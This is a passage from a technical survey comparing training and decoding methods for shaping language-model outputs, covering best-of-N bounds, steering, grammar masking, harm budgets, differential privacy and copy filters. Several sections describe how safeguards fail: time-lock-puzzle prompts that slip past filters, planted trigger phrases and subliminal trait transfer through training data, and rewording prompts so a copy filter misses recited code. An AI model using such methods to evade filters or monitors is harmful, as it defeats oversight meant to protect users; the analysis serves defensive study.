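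Training on samples works because it minimises the KL divergence from the sampled distribution to the model, and that divergence is zero only when the two match. Tomihari and Sato also bound the reward lost when the match is imperfect. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the remaining divergence is 0.02 nats, the fine-tuned model's average reward is at most √(0.02/2), or 0.1, below the sampler's. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise in which an adapter learns only the correction that low-temperature sampling doesn't make.

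Developers can train a model to imitate best-of-N in the same way. The best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1) for an answer of rank u, is an exact tilt with log u as the reward and N − 1 as the strength. A perfect imitation of best-of-16 would therefore be the optimum of KL-penalised training on log u, and would usually differ from the optimum for the raw reward.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the divergence between the two distributions, averaged per token, approaches zero as answers grow longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and that the reward is a sum of local rewards. But even a budget of 0.05 nats per token would require about 22,000 samples for a 200-token answer, and a small average divergence per token can still add up to a large difference over the whole text.

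### A gradient step without new weights

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example text and has no explicit reward to tilt by, but it too affects the output only through the logits. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the change in logits directly. In the soup example, training on "awful" raised its logit and lowered the other two. A real weight update would also shift the logits on other prompts, so the method has to estimate how much of this change would carry over to a given prompt.

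It does so with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues run the model ten times on both the training text and the prompt, each time switching off the same parts for both. If a token's logit rises and falls on both texts together, a correction on one should carry over to the other. For example, if the logit of "awful" moves in step but only half as far on the prompt, the method passes on roughly half the correction. It adds up these corrections over the training text, repeats the calculation for several hundred simulated steps, and adds the total to the prompt's logits.

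The test was to write paper titles, news headlines and tweets in the style of particular authors. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with what the author wrote. With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 0.335, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning on each author and 0.271 for putting five examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.287, 0.259 and 0.198, in the same order. Fine-tuning did better on paper titles with Qwen, at 0.461 against 0.440, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning needs at least 14 times as much computation to match the method on that task. Two annotators preferred the method's style to fine-tuning's in 31 of 50 comparisons, which is too few to rule out chance.

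Outperforming fine-tuning shows that the method is useful, but a faithful copy would only match fine-tuning. There is little direct evidence that the method copies fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared the logit changes from one step of their method and one step of fine-tuning for a single author. The cosine similarity was 0.875 over the ten tokens that their method raised most, which held more than 95 percent of the probability, and 0.601 over the top 50. The calculation also treats the effect of each update as linear, which is reasonable only while the changes stay small. The method does not reproduce changes in the model's internal activations, and Zhang and colleagues leave reasoning and long texts to future work.

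### Steered models against trained ones

Chat models are supposed to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system prompt overrides the user's request, and both override text from tools or documents. They often fail to, and developers usually respond with more training. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested V-Steer, a form of activation steering, as an alternative.

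When a model reads a prompt, each attention head stores a "value" vector for every token and later passes on a weighted sum of these vectors. V-Steer finds the heads where the lower-priority instruction contributes more to the next token's logit than the higher-priority one. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the higher-priority instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-priority one by 0.25. V-Steer makes this edit once, before generation starts, so it adds only about 1 percent to the time per token.

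The table gives overall scores, in percent, on a benchmark of conflicting instructions. The trained models were trained with HieraCRO, a recent method. The last column shows scores with an added prompt that states the hierarchy.

| Model | No intervention | Trained | V-Steer | V-Steer and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 47.6 |
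| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.1 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42.8 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering matches or exceeds training in three of the four models. This holds only with the added prompt, and steering's leads are less than 2 points. Without the prompt, V-Steer outperforms training in one model. Training did clearly better on safety questions, where the best trained Llama model scored 85.5 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for V-Steer with the prompt and 75.4 percent for a simpler version that steers entire messages.

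V-Steer is also given the locations of the two conflicting instructions, which a trained model must infer. The simpler version doesn't need these locations, but at the default strength it lowered Llama's score on MMLU's exam questions from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. Weakening the suppression limited the loss to 1.9 points, and in a separate test of conflicting instructions the model still followed the system prompt 60.6 percent of the time, up from 6.8. When the instructions did not conflict, V-Steer lowered the two safety scores by 7.5 and 8.6 points, so a host would want to switch it on only for real conflicts.

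Training outperformed decoding more clearly in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Their decoding method, LARA, scores each answer by its helpfulness score minus a weight times its harm score. Raising the weight lowers the expected harm of the tilted distribution, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest weight that keeps average harm within a chosen limit. For Llama 3.2 3B, that weight was 0.6. Because the limit applies to average harm, it allows an occasional very harmful answer.

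Best-of-N with this score was the best decoding method. Measured by separate reward and harm models, it was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model with reinforcement learning under the same kind of limit, beat both methods. Token-by-token methods made the model less helpful than it was without steering. Their bonuses only approximate the exact values, and two of the methods score unfinished text in ways that Chittepu and colleagues consider unsound.

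GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, also ranked Safe-RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with the penalty on harm. Chittepu and colleagues report that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. They infer that GPT-4o-mini merges the two into a general impression of quality. That is plausible, but the evidence for tuning the penalty then comes from only one kind of evaluator.

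### Where the equivalence fails

Tilting only reweights answers that the reference model already gives. The bounds in Kang (2026), *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, imply that if rewards differ by at most 1, tilting with strength λ can multiply an answer's probability by at most e^λ. At a strength of 2, a one-in-a-million answer therefore stays rarer than one in 100,000. A much higher strength would make it common, but the decoder would still have to find it, and best-of-N needs about 693,000 draws for a 50% chance of including it.

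Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit, since it can reward only the answers the model produces during training. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Yue and colleagues in which models trained this way did better than their base models with a few attempts per problem, but could do worse with many. They also cite another group's study, in which longer training improved results even with many attempts. Researchers therefore disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning can add. Repeated training can build on rare successes, whereas a decoder starts from the same reference model every time.

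Supervised training has no such limit, because the training text can contain facts and methods that the model would never have produced. Decoding could match it only if the missing information came from elsewhere, such as a second model or a document in the prompt. In an extreme case, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights as a control. The samples became more probable under the model, but accuracy stayed at zero.

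An unreliable reward harms both decoding and training. Tomihari and Sato prove that as power sampling gets stronger, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward used for tilting, and the same calculation works for any reward. In both decoding and training, stronger tilting therefore helps only while the tilted model's higher-scoring answers also tend to be better. Token-by-token decoding adds the scorer's own errors, especially on steered text unlike its training data.

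The routes also differ in how much computation they need. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about as much as generating 30 million. Best-of-16 generates 15 unused answers for every one it returns, so it spends that much computation on unused answers by the time it has delivered 2 million tokens. Training the effect into the weights soon saves computation overall for a popular chatbot, even after counting the computation used to produce the training answers, but it may never do so for thousands of authors who each want a short text in their own style.

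## What can each kind of intervention guarantee?

Training and decoding can sometimes reach the same distribution, but a developer can't make the same promises about both. The strongest promise is certainty about form, for example that every finished answer will be valid JSON. A weaker promise is a bound on probability, for example that no kind of answer will become more than 64 times as likely as it was in the reference model. A measured average, such as a 2 percent rate of harmful answers in a test, is weaker still, because it may not hold for prompts outside the test.

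### Certainty about syntax

Masking can guarantee that every output that reaches its end marker is valid. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, and the program masks the rest. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove this guarantee in *Attention Meets Reachability*. It holds because each chosen token leaves the text completable, and the mask allows the end marker only once the text is complete. An output cut off before its end marker can still be invalid. For example, a 200-token limit can leave half a JSON object.

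Training can't guarantee that a model will never make a syntax error, because the softmax gives every token some probability whatever the weights are. If a well-trained model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a syntax error at each token, about 5 percent of its 500-token outputs will contain at least one.

Masking distorts the distribution over valid outputs. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *The Parser Already Knows* with a model that writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. Their grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the host discarded invalid strings and tried again, each of the 17 valid strings would have a probability of 1/17.

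Masking instead gives the string 00000 a probability of 1/2 and the other 16 strings 1/32 each. The grammar allows both digits at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask forces every remaining digit to be 0.

The mask accounts for whether a valid ending exists, but not for how likely the model is to write one. Alpay and Senturk give an example in which the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40 percent of the time, but then rarely continues with "a". Only about 6 percent of the valid texts it writes without the mask are "ba", and masking raises this to 40 percent.

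Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B. They used total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance between the distribution masking produces and the correct one was 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it was 0.996, but this is an extreme case because the unmodified model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string. The JSON results are more worrying for ordinary use, because hosts often ask models to choose among a few fixed values.

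### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the unmodified model would go on to finish validly:

q\*(token) ∝ p(token) · P(valid ending | text so far + token)

In the binary example, the chance of a valid ending is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1. Multiplying both by 1/2 gives weights in the ratio 1:16, so the model starts with 0 with the correct probability, 1/17. The resulting distribution is the exact tilt with a reward of 1 for valid text and 0 for invalid text, in the limit where the strength λ goes to infinity.

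Nie and colleagues prove that masking needs no correction only when all the allowed tokens have the same chance of leading to a valid ending. They also prove that calculating this chance exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of puzzles. No efficient method is known for #P-hard problems.

Discarding invalid outputs avoids the calculation but can be very slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 of 500 test scripts Llama 3.1 8B wrote for a database program were valid. The paper's alternative starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point and rewrites the rest under the mask. It then accepts or rejects the revision at random, with odds that depend partly on the probability the model assigns to each version. Every version is valid,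 and the distribution of outputs approaches the correct one as the number of revisions grows.

SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, instead learns an approximate correction in advance. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model. At every token they recorded the parser's state, any partly written keyword and the token itself, then labelled each record by whether the whole output was valid. They trained a small classifier to predict this label. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the classifier's prediction to the logits of the allowed tokens. It never restores a masked token, so the syntax guarantee still holds.

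The table gives Mistral 7B's averages over 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. ASAp is an earlier method that learns from its failed attempts as it generates.

| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

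The simpler version of SHIM removed more than three quarters of the divergence and was faster than plain masking, probably because it avoided some long outputs. It beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. The evidence on database queries is limited to four examples. SHIM improved three of them, but its divergence on the one that combined two tables was 0.375, compared with 0.251 for masking. A developer has to fit the classifier separately for each model and grammar, which takes at most five minutes each time.

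Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because of the computation it requires, and it might have done better with more. They also compared distributions only over the valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 ordinary samples. If masking gives too much probability to a text that the model almost never writes, that text may not be among those samples, so the true distortion may be larger than the reported figures.

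Even a perfect correction only restores the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. Suppose a host asks the model whether to approve a loan and allows only "approve" or "reject". If the unconstrained model would nearly always have asked for more information, the host still receives one of those two answers and cannot tell from it that the model would have asked.

### Why harmlessness is not a grammar

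A parser can check syntax from the text alone, but whether a text is harmful also depends on its meaning and the circumstances. "Take four tablets every six hours" may be good advice for one medicine and fatal for another. Banning words doesn't reliably prevent harmful output, because a model can paraphrase, misspell or switch to another language.

Masking also allows any token after which the text can still end validly. Almost any opening can still end harmlessly, and even the first half of a recipe for a weapon could be followed by a refusal. A mask that enforced "harmless" would therefore block nothing until the model was about to write the detail that made the text dangerous.

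A developer can get certainty by choosing a narrower property that concerns only the form of the output. A chatbot restricted to 200 approved answers can't give any other. If a grammar for database queries leaves out every command that changes or deletes data, an agent restricted to that grammar can't write a query that deletes a table. Such rules are valuable where a model acts through commands, but a permitted query could still retrieve someone's medical records.

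### How much likelier can a bad answer become?

A developer who cannot rule out bad answers can still limit how much a method increases their probability. Best-of-N can return a bad answer only if at least one of its N draws is bad. If each draw is bad with probability p, the probability of at least one bad draw is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 draws from the reference model therefore occurs at most 0.64 percent of the time when N is 64. The bound holds for any reward model, even one that scores bad answers highest.

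A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Best-of-64 has a divergence of at most 3.17 nats, but another method with the same divergence could raise the one-in-10,000 failure to about 42 percent. KL divergence is an average, so it allows a rare event to become much more likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a wider family of divergences for best-of-N. The strictest depends on the largest increase in any output's probability rather than the average, and its bound gives the same N-fold limit.

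How much best-of-N reduces failures depends on the reward model and the prompt. The formula in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* implies that if the reward model scores every bad answer below every good one, best-of-N fails only when all N draws are bad. This has probability p^N, where p is the probability that a single answer from the reference model is bad. If p is 1 percent, best-of-4 fails once in 100 million attempts. But if an adversarial prompt makes 99 percent of the reference model's answers harmful, best-of-16 still returns a harmful one 85 percent of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

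A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed for AI agents in general, has such a limit built into its design. It ranks actions by estimated value, then picks from the top fraction q in proportion to how often a base distribution, such as human behaviour, would choose each one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The base probabilities of the actions in the top fraction add up to q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1.

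The same limit applies to expected costs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that picking from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution. Sriraman and Block's remedy for best-of-N returns a random answer from the top 1/M of N draws. This is a quantilizer built from samples, and its expected cost is at most M times that of the base distribution.

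Carey shows that the guarantee limiting harm fails if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. Equally large gains might then offset serious losses in the base distribution, and selection could keep the losses while discarding the gains.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In all three, they did better than agents that maximised the score, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human play in only one. In the pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A likely reason is that Carey trained networks on the highest-scoring human games, while the theorem assumes exact selection. Similarly, best-of-N sampling from a language model has an N-fold limit, but a model fine-tuned on best-of-N answers only approximates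 their distribution, so the limit does not apply to it.

If rewards differ by at most 1, tilting can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^λ, and Kang's bounds limit the decrease to the same factor. The table compares these limits for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers from the reference model.

| Method | Largest increase | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
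| Tilting with λ = 2 and rewards from 0 to 1 | 7.4 times | 0.07% |
| Quantilizer with the top 10 percent | 10 times | 0.10% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 times | 0.64% |
| Best of 6 blocks, four times in a row | 1,296 times | 13% |

When a decoder makes several choices in a row, their individual limits multiply, so four rounds of choosing among six blocks give a limit of 6⁴, or 1,296. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. A host that serves a million requests at a failure rate of 0.64 percent will see about 6,400 failures, compared with 100 from the reference model.

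Tilting can't make a possible answer impossible, because it multiplies the answer's probability by a factor that is always above zero. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, pushing it below one in a billion takes a λ of at least 11.5, even if the reward model gives it the lowest possible score. Removing an answer completely requires a factor of zero. Masking applies that factor to forbidden tokens, and an exact quantilizer applies it to everything below its cutoff. But a quantilizer won't remove a dangerous answer that its scorer ranks above the cutoff.

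Developers can't calculate a comparable limit for activation steering in advance. Wolf and colleagues' lower limit on aligned behaviour assumes that steering favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one, and developers can't check this for all possible answers.

### A budget for harm

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for something close to certainty about harm itself. They assume a cost model that gives every unfinished answer a harm score of zero or more, and a budget that the total score must not exceed. As it generates text, the decoder tracks the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, passages scoring 3, 4 and 5 would reduce it to 7, then 3, then −2, so the last passage would break the limit. (The full method also discounts later scores.) Because scores are never negative, later text can't restore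 the budget.

The decoder assigns an infinite penalty to any answer that uses up its budget, so any way of choosing tokens that has a positive chance of using up the budget has an infinite expected penalty. If some way of choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, the best one therefore stays within the budget with probability one ("almost surely", in mathematical terms).

A limit on the harm of every answer is much stronger than a limit on average harm. If nine answers have a harm score of 0 and a tenth has a score of 50, the average is 5, which is under a limit of 10, but the tenth answer exceeds that limit.

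The theorem rests on two demanding assumptions, that the model has some way to answer the prompt within the budget and that the decoder finds the best policy. InferenceGuard, the practical version, searches for this policy but may not find it. It generates several blocks of text, and a small network that reads the model's internal state predicts which will lead to a finished answer within the budget. The others get a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one. If no block is safe, InferenceGuard makes the tokens it has already tried less likely and draws more, but Ji and colleagues give no limit on how many draws a safe answer may need.

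In tests on a standard set of safety prompts, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 percent of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had. These were the highest safety rates in the comparison, but the 9 percent of Alpaca answers that went over budget show how far the search can fall short of the theorem. Both figures are averages measured with the kind of cost model that guided the search. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a score of zero, the tracker doesn't move, and the answer counts as safe in both the theorem and the test. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, to future work.

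Chittepu and colleagues make a weaker claim for LARA, which limits expected harm. LARA's costs can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If costs run from −10 to 10 and the limit on the average is zero, half the answers could have a cost of 10 as long as the other half had a cost of −10. The limit holds exactly only for the tilted distribution over complete answers, which best-of-N approximates. Chittepu and colleagues describe their method for token-by-token decoding as a heuristic.

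### Judges outside the model

A more accurate cost model would make such guarantees more useful, but there may be limits to what any external judge can detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen the prompts or answers of a model whose developer can't be trusted. They assume a prompt filter runs much faster than the model, since otherwise the filter's owner could use its intelligence instead of the model's. Under this assumption, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no such filter can detect them.

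The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a sealed message that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking prompt whose choice of words encodes the puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open it and follow the harmful instruction inside, but the filter doesn't. Letting the filter rewrite prompts instead of only rejecting them doesn't always help, because a robust enough encoding survives the edits.

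Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about filtering a model's answers. For every model, they construct another model of similar speed and a definition of harm under which all the second model's answers are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the original model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

Both theorems rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. They show that dangerous models of this kind can exist, but not that filters fail on today's chatbots. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, but respond that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million. Their conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety goes further than the theorems. The theorems rule out only a filter that works for every possible model, so a filter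 could still stop most harmful requests to an ordinary model.

The results also matter for controlled decoding, because a scorer that reads only the text has the same limit as an output filter. If it can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, it can't favour the harmless ones. InferenceGuard's network reads the model's internal state, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't apply to it directly, but it learned what counts as harm from an external cost model. The limit doesn't apply to syntax, which an efficient program can check.

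### What removing data can guarantee

A developer can make certain that an exact passage is missing from the training text by searching for it with a program. It is harder to guarantee that a whole subject is missing, and harder still to guarantee that the model won't know about the subject or act on that knowledge. For privacy and copyright, there are bounds on how much a single document can influence the model, but they don't limit the model's overall behavior.

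Even a good filter misses a lot of text. Suppose 0.1 percent of a 5.9-trillion-token corpus, the size used for Olmo 3, concerns a dangerous subject. A filter that catches 99 percent of this text leaves 59 million tokens, or about 590 books of 100,000 tokens each.

The remaining text can also imply what the filter removed. If a developer deletes every statement that a certain compound is poisonous but leaves passages explaining that it releases cyanide in the body, the model may infer that it is poisonous. Likewise, a filter for German text would have missed the statement that taught Berglund and colleagues' model to answer in German as Pangolin.

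Subliminal learning is a harder case, because the training text doesn't describe the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession and gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

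A person or classifier looking for text about cats would approve all of these sequences. The trait must therefore be in the statistics of the numbers, and those statistics affect the weight updates whether or not a reader can see a pattern. Betley and colleagues found something similar with numbers from a model instructed to be evil.

It isn't clear how widely this happens. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in an open Qwen model. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect in its title to LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell from the GPT results whether the effect occurs without LoRA. If it requires LoRA, the risk for pretraining would be much smaller. Even so, the effect means that failing to find a trait in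 a model's fine-tuning data doesn't guarantee that the model will lack it.

A developer also can't assume that a few stray documents will have no effect. Suppose an unusual phrase occurs only in 100 planted documents, where harmful instructions always follow it. In the formula for added text, the weight w of the new documents is then 1 for that phrase, however large the rest of the corpus is, because they are the model's only direct evidence about what follows it. The formula assumes that the model learns the frequencies perfectly, so it doesn't show that 100 documents would be enough in practice. But it does show that a small share of the corpus doesn't guarantee a small effect. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour in unrelated conversations.

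A developer who has changed the training data therefore has to rely on testing to find out how the model behaves. If the model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1 percent. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and a model with a planted trigger phrase could pass the test if none of the prompts contained that phrase.

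## Which one stops a model repeating its training text?

Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation, and that text may be private or under copyright. Tests can miss this, as they can miss a planted trigger phrase, because a model may recite a stranger's phone number only after the right prompt. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that more than 5 percent of the tokens GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote belonged to 50-token passages copied from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that a larger version of this open model could emit nearly a gigabyte of such text. Copying is easier to define than harm, so mathematical guarantees against copying exist for both training and decoding.

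### Removing duplicates

Each extra copy of a passage in the training data makes a model more likely to recite it. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. They removed repetition in two ways. The first deleted any run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere, which cut 7.2 percent of C4's tokens. They found these runs by alphabetically sorting the text that begins at each position in the corpus, which puts identical passages next to each other. The second removed whole documents that nearly matched another, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the city, which cut 3 percent of C4's documents.

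The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9 percent of the tokens written by the model trained on the original data belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.14 percent after exact deduplication and 0.19 percent after near-duplicate removal. The deduplicated models were no worse at predicting new text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel from the same year as further evidence that models memorise duplicated text most readily.

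Deduplicated models still copy some training text when prompted with the start of a passage. Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated passage, the original model reproduced the rest more than 40 percent of the time. The deduplicated models did so less often, but they still copied these passages more than unique ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that coarse deduplication only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text in the Pythia models. Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each passage and does not limit what the model learns from it.

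### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy sets such a limit. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from random choices during training. The bound also covers anything people later do with the model, including prompting it for secrets.

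The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how each batch of data updates the weights. If a record's gradient exceeds a fixed length, DP-SGD shortens it to that length. It then adds enough random noise to hide any one record's remaining influence. Larger batches help because the useful signal grows with batch size while the noise doesn't.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this algorithm for the whole pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter Google model. Their guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a model trained without a certain sequence would print the phone number in it with a probability of one in a billion, training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most 7.5 in a billion.

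The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text. Some documents appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training mixture, and each copy counts as a separate record. Applying the bound seven times gives a factor of e^14, or 1.2 million, which would allow the phone number to appear about once in 800 attempts. Deduplication makes differential privacy more effective by removing these extra copies. A novel fills a hundred sequences or more, so the bound is too weak to be useful for the book as a whole.

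In practice VaultGemma did better than these worst cases. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. They found no exact or close copies, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

### The cost in knowledge

Providing the guarantee takes more computation and lowers the model's quality. VaultGemma trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences and processed some 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 updates, counting repeats. That is about nine times the largest number of tokens used to pretrain any Olmo 3 model.

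*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measures what such models get wrong. The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The table combines their results with benchmark scores from Sinha and colleagues, all in percent. GPT-2 dates from 2019.

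| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11 | 40 | 6 |
| Easy science questions | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | 39 | 61 | 48 |
| Correct claims, AI articles | 43 | 52 | 28 |
| Correct claims, science articles | 40 | 50 | 39 |

The science articles in the last row date from after 2020, so GPT-2 can't have been trained on them. VaultGemma probably was, but it was no more accurate than GPT-2. Gemma 3 is not a perfect comparison, since its training differed in other ways. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data but has twice as many parameters, scored 49 and 50 percent on the two sets of articles.

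Ramesh and colleagues traced the errors to flatter token distributions. In models they fine-tuned with differential privacy, it took more tokens to make up the top 90 percent of the probability. On new material, the ranking of candidate tokens also changed, which raising the temperature would not do. When the models hadn't learned a fact, they therefore tended to state something false rather than leave it out.

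In another experiment, the team taught GPT-2 the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model could learn a capital from one mention per pass through the data. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 mentions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the capitals. These thresholds don't carry over to large training runs, since VaultGemma learned some trivia at an ε of 2. But the conflict remains, because the definition of differential privacy treats a secret and a rare fact the same way if each occurs in one record.

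### Blocking strings

A host can instead block copying during generation. MemFree, a method from Ippolito and colleagues, masks any token that would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. It looks up these runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a real one. For an 800-gigabyte corpus, a filter containing every ten-token run takes 40.5 gigabytes.

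With that full table, the model can't repeat any run of ten tokens from its training text. The version Ippolito and colleagues tested stored only runs that occur at least ten times, so it would not have protected a medical record that occurs once.

Close copies get through either table. Changing every tenth token breaks every run of ten matching tokens but leaves the text 90 percent identical to the original. GPT-Neo models sometimes produced text like this without being instructed to evade the filter. When the mask removed the exact next token, the model was likely to substitute a synonym, a misspelling or a different space, and could then resume the memorised passage. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, had a filter against matches of about 150 characters. The filter correctly blocked a famous function from the video game Quake, but Copilot wrote the function out in full when the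 prompt put it in comments or gave the variables French names.

Like any mask, MemFree does not change what the model knows, so it guarantees only that the model will not repeat certain strings. The model can still reveal the information they contain. Even a phone number can appear unchanged if it is shorter than ten tokens and the words around it differ from those in the training text. Preventing shorter runs of tokens would block more phone numbers, but also more ordinary phrases.

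### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model's output with that of a model that never saw the work in question. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every answer y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

The same inequality holds for any set of answers, including all those that closely resemble C. If the safe model would produce such an answer once in a billion attempts and k is 3, then p does so at most eight times in a billion. (Vyas and colleagues also give a version based on KL divergence, which limits an average instead of the worst case.)

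Training a separate safe model for every work would cost too much, but two models are enough if each work occurs in only one document. The developer splits the data in half and trains a model on each half. For every possible answer, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In this example, a novel is in the first half, and the prompt has three possible continuations.

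| Continuation | Trained on the novel | Not trained on it | Smaller value | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from the novel | 0.4 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000017 |
| First original sentence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Second original sentence | 0.2 | 0.499999 | 0.2 | 0.333 |

The smaller values add up to 0.6, so renormalising multiplies each by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. No answer can become more than 1.67 times as likely as it was in either model, which makes k about 0.74 bits. The first model recited the novel 40 percent of the time, while the combined model recites it about twice in a million attempts. If the novel were in both halves, both models could have memorised it, and taking the smaller value would no longer help.

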